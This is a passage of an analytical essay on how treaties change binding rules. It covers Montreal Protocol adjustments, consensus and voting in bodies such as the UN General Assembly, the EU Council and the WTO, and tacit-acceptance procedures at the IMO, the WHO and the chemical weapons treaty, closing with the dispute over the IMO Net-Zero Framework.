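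The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption. The United States ratified it in 2022. By January 2026, more than nine years after adoption, 172 countries had ratified it, but about 25 parties to the Protocol still had not.

In 2007, the small island state of Micronesia campaigned for an adjustment to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) sooner, and succeeded in about six months. HCFCs were early substitutes for CFCs that do less harm to ozone. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the HFC amendment in 2009, and the parties adopted it seven years later. The procedure explains only part of the difference in speed. HCFCs were already on the list, so the parties only had to agree on dates. For HFCs, they first had to decide whether an ozone treaty should regulate a climate problem. Now that HFCs are listed,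 the parties can tighten their limits by adjustment too.

### Seven rounds of adjustment

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments, with none since 2018. Many of the end dates in the table below allow exceptions for uses that the parties accept as essential or critical. The dates apply to industrialised countries unless the table mentions developing countries.

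| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons to end by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide to end by 2010; developing countries to freeze HCFCs in 2016 and end them by 2040 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end by 2005, and by 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Steps to end, by 2010, the production of CFCs and halons still allowed for developing countries' basic needs |
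| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries to freeze HCFCs in 2013 and end nearly all use by 2030; a deeper cut for industrialised countries in 2010 |
| Quito, 2018 | A few more uses permitted for the small remaining HCFC allowance, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment |

Until 2007, the consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required industrialised countries to cut HCFCs by 65 percent from 2010. The parties then raised the required cut to 75 percent.

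Not every round made the limits stricter. The 2018 changes gave countries slightly more freedom, and one of the 1995 changes confirmed that developing countries could comply with the London limits ten years late. If the parties agree, they can therefore use the same procedure to correct a limit that turns out to be impractical.

The early rounds suggest that governments could accept a compromise more readily because the limits were easy to revise. UNEP's report of the London meeting records that many industrialised governments wanted to end CFCs by 1997. The parties settled on 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. If each change had needed a new round of ratifications, the governments that wanted 1997 would have had more reason to hold out for it in London.

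There is no sign that the parties have ever put an adjustment to a vote. Hollis, whom Helfer quotes, found in 2005 that they had adopted every adjustment by consensus, which covers the first five rounds. They also agreed to the 2007 changes by consensus. The evidence for the 2018 round is thinner because UNEP's list does not record how the parties adopted it.

The two-thirds clause may still have influenced the talks, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. But no government appears to have been outvoted on a limit and then had to decide whether to obey it. The Protocol is good evidence that states will accept stricter limits without ratifying each one, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit they had opposed throughout the talks.

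Helfer cites Brunnée's finding that, besides the Montreal Protocol, only a handful of environmental treaties let the parties change similarly substantive annexes without letting any party opt out, and those treaties require consensus.

### What else helped the ozone layer recover

Birmpili reports that the parties had phased out 99 percent of the baseline production and consumption of controlled ozone-destroying chemicals by 2018. The Antarctic ozone hole had stopped growing, and without the Protocol it would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013. She expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2050 worldwide and around 2070 over Antarctica. More recent estimates are about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for Antarctica.

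The 99 percent figure is based largely on government reports, which can miss illegal production. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The breach was serious but small compared with the world's use of CFCs in the 1980s.

The adjustment procedure was one of several causes of this success, and the arrival of substitutes was another. Helfer writes that the companies that made most of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals developed affordable replacements, which showed governments how far they could tighten the rules. At the London meeting, many industrialised countries said that their national programmes were already well ahead of the Protocol's schedule. Some of the new limits may therefore have required only what these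 countries would have done anyway.

But the rules also encouraged companies to look for substitutes. Birmpili credits the Protocol with giving industry a reason to invest in research on them, and some governments said in London that deadlines had pushed their own companies to find replacements. A deadline would presumably push companies harder if they expected governments to enforce it and perhaps bring it forward. The effects of the procedure and the technology are therefore hard to separate, because each made the other more useful.

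Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join and stay. From 1 January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A country that stayed out risked losing its supply if it produced none of these chemicals, or its customers if it did produce them. It could avoid the bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the limits, so it had little chance to free ride by refusing to join.

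The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Birmpili puts its contributions at more than 3.8 billion dollars between 1991 and 2018, or roughly 140 million a year. In London, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least 9 million dollars for the first three years, and 15 million if other major consumers joined.

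The amendment also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this funding and on access to technology. A developing country can notify the secretariat that inadequate help has left it unable to meet a limit. The other parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then they can't use the non-compliance procedure against it. A new limit still binds every party, but a poor country that can't afford to meet it has some protection. The losing states Guzman describes, which refuse a rule because nobody compensates them, had less reason to refuse here.

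The Protocol listed eight ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, and the parties eventually agreed to phase out nearly 100. They could add the rest only by amendments, which states then had to ratify. Adjustments affected timing most, especially in 1992. The table shows the CFC consumption allowed to an industrialised country under the London and Copenhagen limits, as a percentage of its 1986 consumption.

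| Limits | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 100 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 245 |
| Copenhagen | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The Copenhagen adjustment cut total permitted consumption by 195 units, almost two years of consumption at the 1986 rate. Actual consumption probably fell by less, because some countries were already below the London limits and Article 2(11) lets any party adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires. An ordinary amendment with the same dates would also have reduced consumption in countries that ratified it quickly or acted before it took effect. The adjustment made the most difference in countries that would have ratified late or not at all, but nobody can know how many of the 195 units they would have used.

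## Why states rarely outvote each other

The Montreal Protocol's parties can change limits by a two-thirds vote, but they appear never to have done so. Members of many other international bodies also keep negotiating until nobody objects, even when a majority could settle the matter by voting. An unused voting clause may be pointless, or it may lead objectors to give way because they know they could be outvoted.

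### How often international bodies vote

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and a simple majority can adopt most resolutions. In its 71st session, which began in 2016, the Assembly adopted 247 of its 330 resolutions without a vote, according to American Model United Nations' *Consensus Building at the United Nations*. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* puts the usual share at roughly 80 percent. Most of these resolutions are only recommendations, and states are less likely to carry out a text they did not support, so sponsors want wide agreement.

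The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, makes binding laws. It can decide about 80 percent of its legislative work by qualified majority, which takes 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Voting system*). Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, examined more than 1,300 public votes between the start of the Lisbon Treaty and September 2023. No state voted against in almost 83 percent of them, and every state voted in favour in 64 percent. The United Kingdom was outvoted 167 times, in 16 percent of the votes held while it was a member, but France was outvoted only five times. Votes with four or more states on the losing side were rare.

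These figures probably overstate how easily governments agree, because they include only proposals that reached a public vote and leave out those that governments dropped or are still arguing about.

Economic organisations also prefer consensus. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) points out that the World Trade Organization could decide by simple majority but rarely does. At the International Monetary Fund, the chair is supposed to judge the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a formal vote. Systematic data on actual votes are harder to find than data on voting rules. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015), for example, compiles the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations, but those rules don't show how often members use them.

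Consensus has recently become less common in the EU Council. *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the Brussels consultancy EUmatrix, found that governments adopted over 70 percent of decisions unanimously between 2020 and 2022, but less than 60 percent by early 2025. Its 2026 update, *EU Council*, describes the same trend and names Hungary as the main outlier.

The change at the General Assembly was sharper. In December 2025, the Assembly voted on all 41 resolutions from its economic committee, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Its committee on social and human rights issues had voted on 41 of 56 proposals. A table from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists 119 resolutions, numbered 141 to 259, that the Assembly adopted between December 2025 and May 2026. Members voted on 69 of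 them, including one creating an International Coffee Day, which passed by 150 votes to 1.

This does not mean that majorities have become more willing to overrule minorities, since any single member can demand a vote. In 47 of the 69 cases, no more than three states voted against. The United States cast the only vote against a resolution on reducing disaster risk, which 181 states supported. Its representative said that it had stopped negotiating on texts it considered divisive and irrelevant. The sponsors would mostly have preferred consensus. The United Nations reported that the chief negotiator of a humanitarian resolution, which had passed by consensus for 33 years, withdrew the text when two delegations proposed amendments.

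### What a majority risks by voting

An outvoted state may refuse to comply, as Helfer warns. In September 2015, EU ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary challenged the decision in the EU's highest court, lost in 2017, and still took in nobody under the scheme. In 2020, the court ruled that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired.

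An outvoted state may also stop paying its dues or leave. In 2011, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law barred funding for a UN agency that admitted Palestine, so the United States stopped paying its dues, 22 percent of UNESCO's budget. The United States left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

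States in the majority today expect to be in the minority sometimes. Suppose a government expects to win nine of the next ten votes, gaining 1 point from each, but to lose 15 points in the tenth. It would end up 6 points behind, so it would do better if all states avoided outvoting each other on matters the outvoted state considered vital. According to von Ondarza and Stürzer, the Baltic countries worry about being outvoted on EU policy towards Russia, and Greece and Cyprus worry about being outvoted on policy towards Turkey.

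Finally, states have equal votes even when the outcome depends more on some of them than on others. The conference that negotiated the UN law of the sea treaty in the 1970s had to decide who would control mining on the deep seabed. Developing countries had enough votes to dominate the conference, but only a few industrial countries had the technology to mine there. Lockwood Payton explains that the industrial countries secured a commitment to consensus because they could refuse to join a treaty they disliked. The conference could vote on a question only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts at consensus had failed.

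In April 1982, the United States demanded a vote on the finished text of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but most industrial countries stayed out until a 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed mining rules in their favour. The developing countries had to give up much of what they had won in the vote because they needed the industrial countries to take part. The United States has still not joined.

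### How power works behind consensus in trade

The American trade lawyer Richard Steinberg argues in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that consensus does not guarantee small countries good outcomes, even though every state can block a decision. His paper covers the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When states bargain by the rules, each can veto a proposal that would harm it, so consensus produces agreements that leave no state worse off and benefit them roughly equally. But states can also bargain with power that the rules do not mention, such as the threat to close a large market. This gives some countries more influence without giving them more votes, which Steinberg calls "invisibly weighting" the process. He finds that governments launched rounds of trade talks through rules-based bargaining and concluded them through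 power-based bargaining.

The Uruguay Round, which led to the World Trade Organization, shows the difference. A group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting it, and the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to add subjects the group wanted. Lockwood Payton thinks the industrial countries would probably have lost a vote. In December 1988, Argentina threatened to block agreement on everything else unless governments reached a deal on agriculture. Other governments had dismissed such warnings as rhetoric, according to SUNS (1988), a trade news service. When American and European negotiators failed to agree on agriculture, Argentina and four other Latin American countries held up the rest of the package, and governments could not complete it until the following April.

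The Uruguay Round ended differently. GATT members had promised one another "most-favoured-nation" treatment, meaning that each gave all the others its lowest tariffs. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) describes a 1991 plan by American and European negotiators, who called it "the power play," to withdraw from the old GATT and sign a nearly identical agreement. The new agreement would guarantee their low tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole Uruguay package. Developing countries, which had refused parts of that package, could still say no, but they would lose their guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

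A vote would not have protected these countries, because a majority could not make the United States and Europe stay in the old agreement. The two powers had no use for a vote either, because their threat to leave was stronger. Steinberg argues that they kept the consensus rule because it encouraged other governments to reveal what they wanted and would accept, which helped the powerful states write proposals. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because states are formally equal but power determines the result.

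The power play became harder to repeat. By 2009, the European Community had separate trade agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, so these partners would keep their market access even if the worldwide agreement ended. Developing countries had also learned to combine their demands. In earlier talks, a large economy could split a coalition by offering one member a concession on the single issue it cared about, but this was harder when the coalition had a joint position on many issues. Steinberg thinks these changes, along with deeper disagreements over what to liberalise, explain much of the deadlock in the Doha Round. Consensus had produced agreements only while large economies could make refusal damaging for other countries. A credible threat to vote might also push countries to agree, with less dependence on market size.

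### What an unused vote changes

An invented example shows how a vote can matter even if states never hold it. A proposed rule would benefit 99 states by 2 each, or 198 in total, and leave the remaining state worse off by 18. The 99 can offer the objector money or some other concession of equal value. By a standard assumption in bargaining theory, the two sides share equally whatever they gain by agreeing, compared with what each would get if the talks failed.

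If the objector has a veto, failed talks leave every state with 0. A deal creates a net gain of 180, which the two sides split equally, 90 each. The other 99 states must pay the objector 108, which covers its cost of 18 and gives it 90 more.

Now suppose the 99 can adopt the rule by vote if talks fail. The objector would comply only in part, which would cost it 8 and reduce the others' benefit from 198 to 158. Together, the two sides would gain 150 from a vote and 180 from a deal. If they make a deal and split the extra 30 equally, each side gets 15 more than it would after a vote, so the objector ends with 7 and the others with 173. The others' payment to the objector falls from 108 to 25.

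| If the talks fail | Others receive | Objector receives | Payment in a deal | Objector's result after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, because of the veto | 0 | 0 | 108 | 90 |
| A vote, and the objector complies in part | 158 | −8 | 25 | 7 |
| A vote, and the objector complies fully | 198 | −18 | 0 | −18 |

In the second row, both sides prefer a deal to a vote, so they reach consensus, and the records don't show that the option of voting affected the deal. That option still leaves the objector 83 worse off. In the third row, the majority gains nothing by paying and can simply vote. A state's readiness to disobey therefore gives it some of the bargaining power of a veto. If it could wreck the rule by staying out, without losing anything itself, a vote would gain the others nothing and the payment would go back up to 108. The industrial countries were in roughly this situation on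 seabed mining.

The threat of a vote must also be believable. If both sides think there is only a 10 percent chance that failed talks would lead to a vote, and otherwise expect no rule, the payment is about 100, almost as much as with a veto. A body that never votes may therefore lose most of the benefit of having the power to vote, unless its members think it would vote this time if talks failed.

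Lockwood Payton calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote" and argues that states favour consensus when they expect to lose a vote. Which states expect to lose depends on the voting rule as well as on wealth. In the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted, industrial countries were about 15 percent of the members but held 64 percent of the votes on the main board. Developing countries therefore have more reason to want consensus in the Fund, while industrial countries have more reason to want it in the General Assembly. Some scholars find that the Fund's consensus decisions differ little from what a weighted vote would produce, as the example predicts when everybody knows who would win.

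### Four decisions over objections

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the lists of controlled drugs in the 1961 drug convention by simple majority. In December 2020, it voted 27 to 25, with Ukraine abstaining, to accept a World Health Organization recommendation to remove cannabis from the list of especially dangerous drugs. The change applied to every party to the convention, although most had no seat on the 53-member commission. The losing governments had to change very little, because cannabis stayed on another list that limits it to medical and scientific use, and countries could keep stricter national laws.

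The Stockholm Convention restricts chemicals that persist in the environment. In May 2015, India objected to banning pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, although an expert committee had recommended the ban. The parties held the convention's first vote and approved the ban by 94 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Approval required three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties* for the ozone treaties also leave abstentions out of the count. India had declared when it joined the convention that new listings would bind it only if it ratified them. In 2020 it ratified seven other listings, but not the one for pentachlorophenol. The vote stopped India from holding up the ban for the other parties, but did not bind India to it.

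The third case was more hostile. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could investigate whether a chemical attack had taken place in Syria, but after Russia blocked the renewal of a joint investigation with the UN in 2017, no international inspectors had authority to say who was responsible. In June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to have the organisation's staff identify those responsible. Russia called the decision illegitimate and opposed funding for it, but in November the members approved the budget by 99 votes to 27. The new investigation team published its first findings in April 2020, attributing three attacks in 2017 to the Syrian air force. A year later, the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The majority could get results without Russia's or Syria's cooperation because the organisation's own staff did the work.

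The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. At the Cancún climate conference in December 2010, Bolivia objected that the proposed agreements were too weak. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister chairing the conference, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto, and declared the texts adopted without a vote. Other delegations applauded. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case, and the parties later set up the climate fund that the agreements had promised.

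The method caused more trouble when the objector was a large country. At the 2012 conference in Doha, the chair declared decisions adopted while Russia was trying to object. In June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine insisted on a formal discussion of how the parties make decisions, and their dispute over the agenda blocked all work in one of the convention's two main working bodies for a two-week session.

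In the first three cases, the winners did not need the losers to do anything burdensome. The EU's vote on asylum seekers did require this, and it failed in Hungary. A binding limit on something a state wants to keep doing would be more like the asylum case.

### Demands for voting in the plastics and climate talks

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022. The draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote on substantive matters if efforts to reach consensus failed. At the Paris session in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries opposed voting, and the argument took up about two of the session's five days. The delegates recorded their disagreement and moved on. Talks in Geneva ended in August 2025 without a treaty, and some governments and campaigners again called for a vote.

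A vote might not have produced the strong treaty they wanted. In late 2024, more than 100 countries had supported a proposal to aim for lower plastic production. If 180 countries had voted, the proposal would have needed 120. It could have passed if enough others had abstained, but large producers could then have refused to ratify the treaty. The possibility of a vote would still have given these producers a reason to make an offer, as in the example of the 99 states, if they cared what the treaty said.

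In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed letting the climate talks decide by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails, but the proposal has made no progress. The convention already allows amendments to be adopted by a three-quarters vote, so supporters could try to add the voting rule that way, but the amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. In June 2025, more than 200 civil society groups called for majority decisions in the talks. At the Belém conference that November, Colombia protested that the chair had declared texts adopted without letting it object. The chair suspended the session, then let the decisions stand.

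Governments do vote on climate questions elsewhere. In May 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the International Court of Justice's opinion about states' climate obligations by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. But the resolution is not binding, so it does not require the eight states that opposed it to change what they do.

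### Whether voting powers make consensus easier

von Ondarza and Stürzer conclude that majority voting in the EU mainly pushes governments towards compromise. The obvious comparison is with subjects on which each EU government has a veto. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) report 48 vetoed decisions, the latest being Hungary's opposition to a 90-billion-euro package for Ukraine, and say that governments increasingly use the veto to extract concessions. However, EU governments kept the veto for the subjects they considered most sensitive, and would probably have found these harder to agree on under any rule. A fairer test would follow one subject before and after a change from unanimity to majority voting.

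States fight hard over the voting rule itself, which is better evidence that they probably think the power to outvote each other matters. Hungary and Poland repeatedly tried to move the EU's asylum reform from the ministers, who could vote, to the heads of government, who needed unanimity, but the other governments refused. Industrial countries insisted on consensus before negotiating the law of the sea. Opponents of a strong plastics treaty spent days resisting a voting clause that might never have been used.

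Governments may fear a voting clause most when it is new and nobody knows whether the majority will use it. In the EU, at least one government votes against the result in about one decision in six, so the threat is believable. The Montreal Protocol has no such record of contested votes, but its trade restrictions and its fund gave reluctant governments other reasons to go along. A new treaty with the same clause but none of those advantages would depend much more on whether members were willing to hold a vote and whether the losers were willing to obey it.

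## Rules that bind by silence unless a state opts out

A majority that is reluctant to outvote a government can let it opt out instead. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, a government that stays silent is treated as having consented. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has relied on tacit acceptance for about fifty years. Its members adopted it after the ordinary way of amending treaties had failed.

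### Why shipping rules stopped waiting for ratification

Governments amended the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of these amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. Amendments to early shipping treaties usually had to be accepted by two-thirds of the parties, which was normally more states than the treaty itself had needed to enter into force. Governments put all the changes into a new convention in 1974, which entered into force in 1980, fourteen years after the first amendments.

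The 1974 convention began treating silence as acceptance for most of its technical rules. An amendment counts as accepted after a set period unless more than one-third of the parties, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The period is two years, but the treaty text on i-law, a legal database, shows that governments can choose another period of at least one year by a two-thirds vote. The amendment enters into force six months after it is accepted. A state that objected is exempt, and any other state can postpone the change for itself by up to a year. Amendments to the convention's main articles still need explicit acceptance.

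Suppose 60 of a treaty's 108 parties support a change, 20 oppose it and 28 take no action. If two-thirds must accept the change, it fails because it has 60 of the 72 acceptances it needs. If one-third must object to stop it, it passes because only 20 parties object and 36 would have to. The results differ because the 28 silent parties count against the change under the old procedure and for it under the new one.

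MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, uses a similar procedure, with at least ten months for objections and another six before the rule applies. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* records that in April 2025 the committee adopted amendments to a technical code on nitrogen oxides from ship engines. The amendments were to count as accepted on 1 September 2026 and enter into force on 1 March 2027, less than two years after adoption.

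The IMO says amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months. Changes to the IMO's founding convention still need express acceptance. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* records that a set adopted in November 1993 entered into force in November 2002, although it did little more than enlarge the organisation's council.

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from rules that few governments opposed. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the international shipowners' association BIMCO, describes the usual MARPOL amendments as uncontentious. Tacit acceptance clearly solves the problem of governments that are slow to act, but the IMO's record provides much less evidence of how it works when governments are determined to stop a rule.

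### What one objection does

Changes to the International Health Regulations, which set out how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks, also bind countries that stay silent. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopt the changes at the World Health Assembly, and each country can then reject a change or enter a reservation before a strict deadline. Unlike in shipping, a change still takes effect for the other countries no matter how many reject it. According to a WHO notice published by the Government of Canada, late rejections of an earlier amendment would have no effect.

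The Chemical Weapons Convention works differently, because a party cannot exempt itself from a change by objecting to it. Amendments to the convention's main articles need ratification, but Article XV provides a shorter route for technical and administrative changes to its annexes, including all changes to its lists of chemicals. After a party proposes a change, the convention's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the Council recommends acceptance and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds every party 180 days after the organisation's director-general announces that it has been approved. The process can take about a year. If any party objects, a conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

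| | Ship pollution rules | Health regulations | Lists of chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Two-thirds of the parties voting adopt the change | The World Health Assembly adopts it | The Executive Council recommends it |
| Time to object | At least 10 months | 10 months | 90 days |
| Effect of one objection | Exempts the objector | Exempts the objector | Sends the change to a conference of all parties |
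| What stops the change for everyone | Objections from one-third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Nothing | Failure to win two-thirds of the votes at the conference |
| When it takes effect | 6 months after the time to object ends | 12 months after the WHO's notice | 180 days after notice of approval |

The convention's parties used this route to list Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The convention already banned using these agents as weapons, but listing them would also require states to declare them and accept inspections.

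Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents in October 2018. The Council recommended the addition in January 2019, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. Russia then objected within the 90 days, which sent the proposal to the conference. Russia had also proposed adding other chemicals, and the Council backed a revised version of that list. In November 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

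The listing took almost twenty months, but it bound Russia. An objection would have led to a vote that Russia could not be sure of winning, and the other parties could offer to list its chemicals too. These incentives, rather than silence, settled the matter. The changes were the first to the convention's lists of chemicals, so there is little evidence of how the procedure works when nobody objects.

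### The health amendments of 2024

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Assembly adopted broad amendments to the health regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, which created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations. According to a British government answer to the UK Parliament, the WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the amendments entered into force two months after that deadline.

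The process took less than sixteen months, including almost four before the WHO sent the notice. It would have taken a year longer under the previous timetable, which gave states 18 months to object and brought amendments into force 24 months after notice. An amendment adopted in 2022 shortened both periods. A few states rejected that amendment and kept the longer ones.

WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports 196 parties to the regulations. The United States, Italy and a few other countries rejected the amendments. By contrast, the separate Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, needs ratification before it can enter into force, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries.

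The US secretaries of health and state gave the government's reasons in a joint statement, which the health department, HHS, published the day before the deadline. They argued that the amendments widened the WHO's authority, had too little public input and used vague terms. They also objected to provisions on "equitable access" to health products and on digital health documents, which they considered a threat to privacy and personal liberty. The amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO.

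Some of these objections concern real policy choices, but HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) was wrong to say that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that the WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. It also describes digital health certificates as a possibility, whereas the American statement said that countries would have to adopt them.

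The opt-out worked as intended, since the United States avoided the new duties and its rejection didn't delay them for other states. But ten months is a short time for a government that must first ask its parliament, so some governments may reject a change only to gain time.

### The fight over shipping emissions

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework was a harder test because it would cost some countries and companies a great deal. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. Ships above the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund. Supporters drafted the framework as a new chapter of MARPOL's air pollution annex (Annex VI), so it fell under the procedure normally used for technical updates.

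The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course for net zero*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers. The committee still had to adopt it in October, by a two-thirds majority of the Annex VI parties present and voting. If the parties had then stayed silent, it would have entered into force late in 2027, just before ships were due to start monitoring their emissions under the new rules in January 2028.

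The United States did not attend the April meeting but campaigned against the framework over the summer. Tristan Smith, a shipping researcher at University College London, told the Baltic Exchange that American threats of tariffs and reprisals had changed governments' positions. During the October meeting, President Trump said the United States would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form," S&P Global reported.

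The day before his statement, the United States had asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance, under which two-thirds of the parties would have to accept the framework in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* describes the debate. The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that the proposal was divisive and expensive enough to require the slower procedure, and the United States accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, the usual procedure. India called it crucial, and Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work." Supporters pointed out that nobody had questioned the procedure during drafting.

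The request for explicit acceptance was within the rules. MARPOL lets the committee choose that procedure when it adopts an amendment, and requires it for an entirely new annex. It was also reasonable to argue that states had agreed to be bound by silence on engine standards and fuel quality, and had not foreseen a worldwide charge on emissions. BIMCO reports that several governments thought the charge went beyond the convention's scope, but that the IMO's legal staff had advised that the parties could include it if they chose to. States that joined MARPOL had accepted a procedure for changing its annexes, with no clear limit on the extent of the changes.

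The choice of procedure mattered because a few countries register much of the world's fleet. *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026), from the marine fuel news service ENGINE, quotes an estimate that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have 46.5 percent of the world's tonnage by carrying capacity. The treaty measures tonnage differently, but the shares are probably similar. These three would need only a little more tonnage to block the framework under tacit acceptance, but they would have to object formally. Under explicit acceptance, they could nearly block it by doing nothing. Without them, the framework would still need acceptance from at least 72 of the 108 parties, including almost every other country with a large fleet.

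The committee never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The motion needed only a simple majority, and states that could not have voted on the framework itself could vote on the adjournment. The 127 delegations that took part outnumbered the parties to Annex VI by 19. According to ENGINE, 15 countries that had supported the draft in April, including China, India and Panama, voted for the delay, and ten others, including Greece and Japan, abstained.

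In March 2026, the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee kept the draft under consideration at its spring session but invited governments to propose changes. In September, the framework came through another round of talks largely intact, Mike Schuler reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026), published by the news site gCaptain.

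Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that a working group failed to agree on a text in November, and that several delegations argued that mandatory payments did not belong in Annex VI. On 4 December, governments put off adoption of the Net-Zero Framework for a second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Talks will continue in 2027. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), published a day earlier, reports that the revised proposal reopens the fuel targets and changes the two levels of compliance, and that the expected start has moved from 2027 to 2029.

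The October adjournment also delayed three minor amendments, including stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the committee adopted those limits in the spring of 2026, with entry into force set for September 2027. The committee could therefore still pass rules by tacit acceptance when few governments objected.

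The dispute suggests that tacit acceptance moves opposition to an earlier stage. Under the old procedure, a government could let a text pass and never ratify it. Under tacit acceptance, a government that dislikes the text has to oppose it before adoption or object afterwards, because silence will bind it. A powerful government may prefer to oppose the text before adoption. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratifications, but supporters still need enough votes to adopt the rule.

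### When a treaty can afford opt-outs

The United States could have opted out of the shipping framework if the committee had adopted it. Instead it tried to block the framework for everyone, probably in part because opting out would have given it little protection. Under MARPOL, a party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and the other parties must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own. US-registered ships would therefore still have had to meet the limits in other countries' ports. American importers would also have paid higher freight costs on foreign ships.

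Port inspections make opt-outs much less damaging in shipping. A state that opts out of a safety rule cannot easily give its shipowners an advantage unless they avoid ports that enforce it. Inspectors can check a ship's equipment, but collecting payments for a global fund from a hostile country's fleet would be harder, and nobody has tried it.

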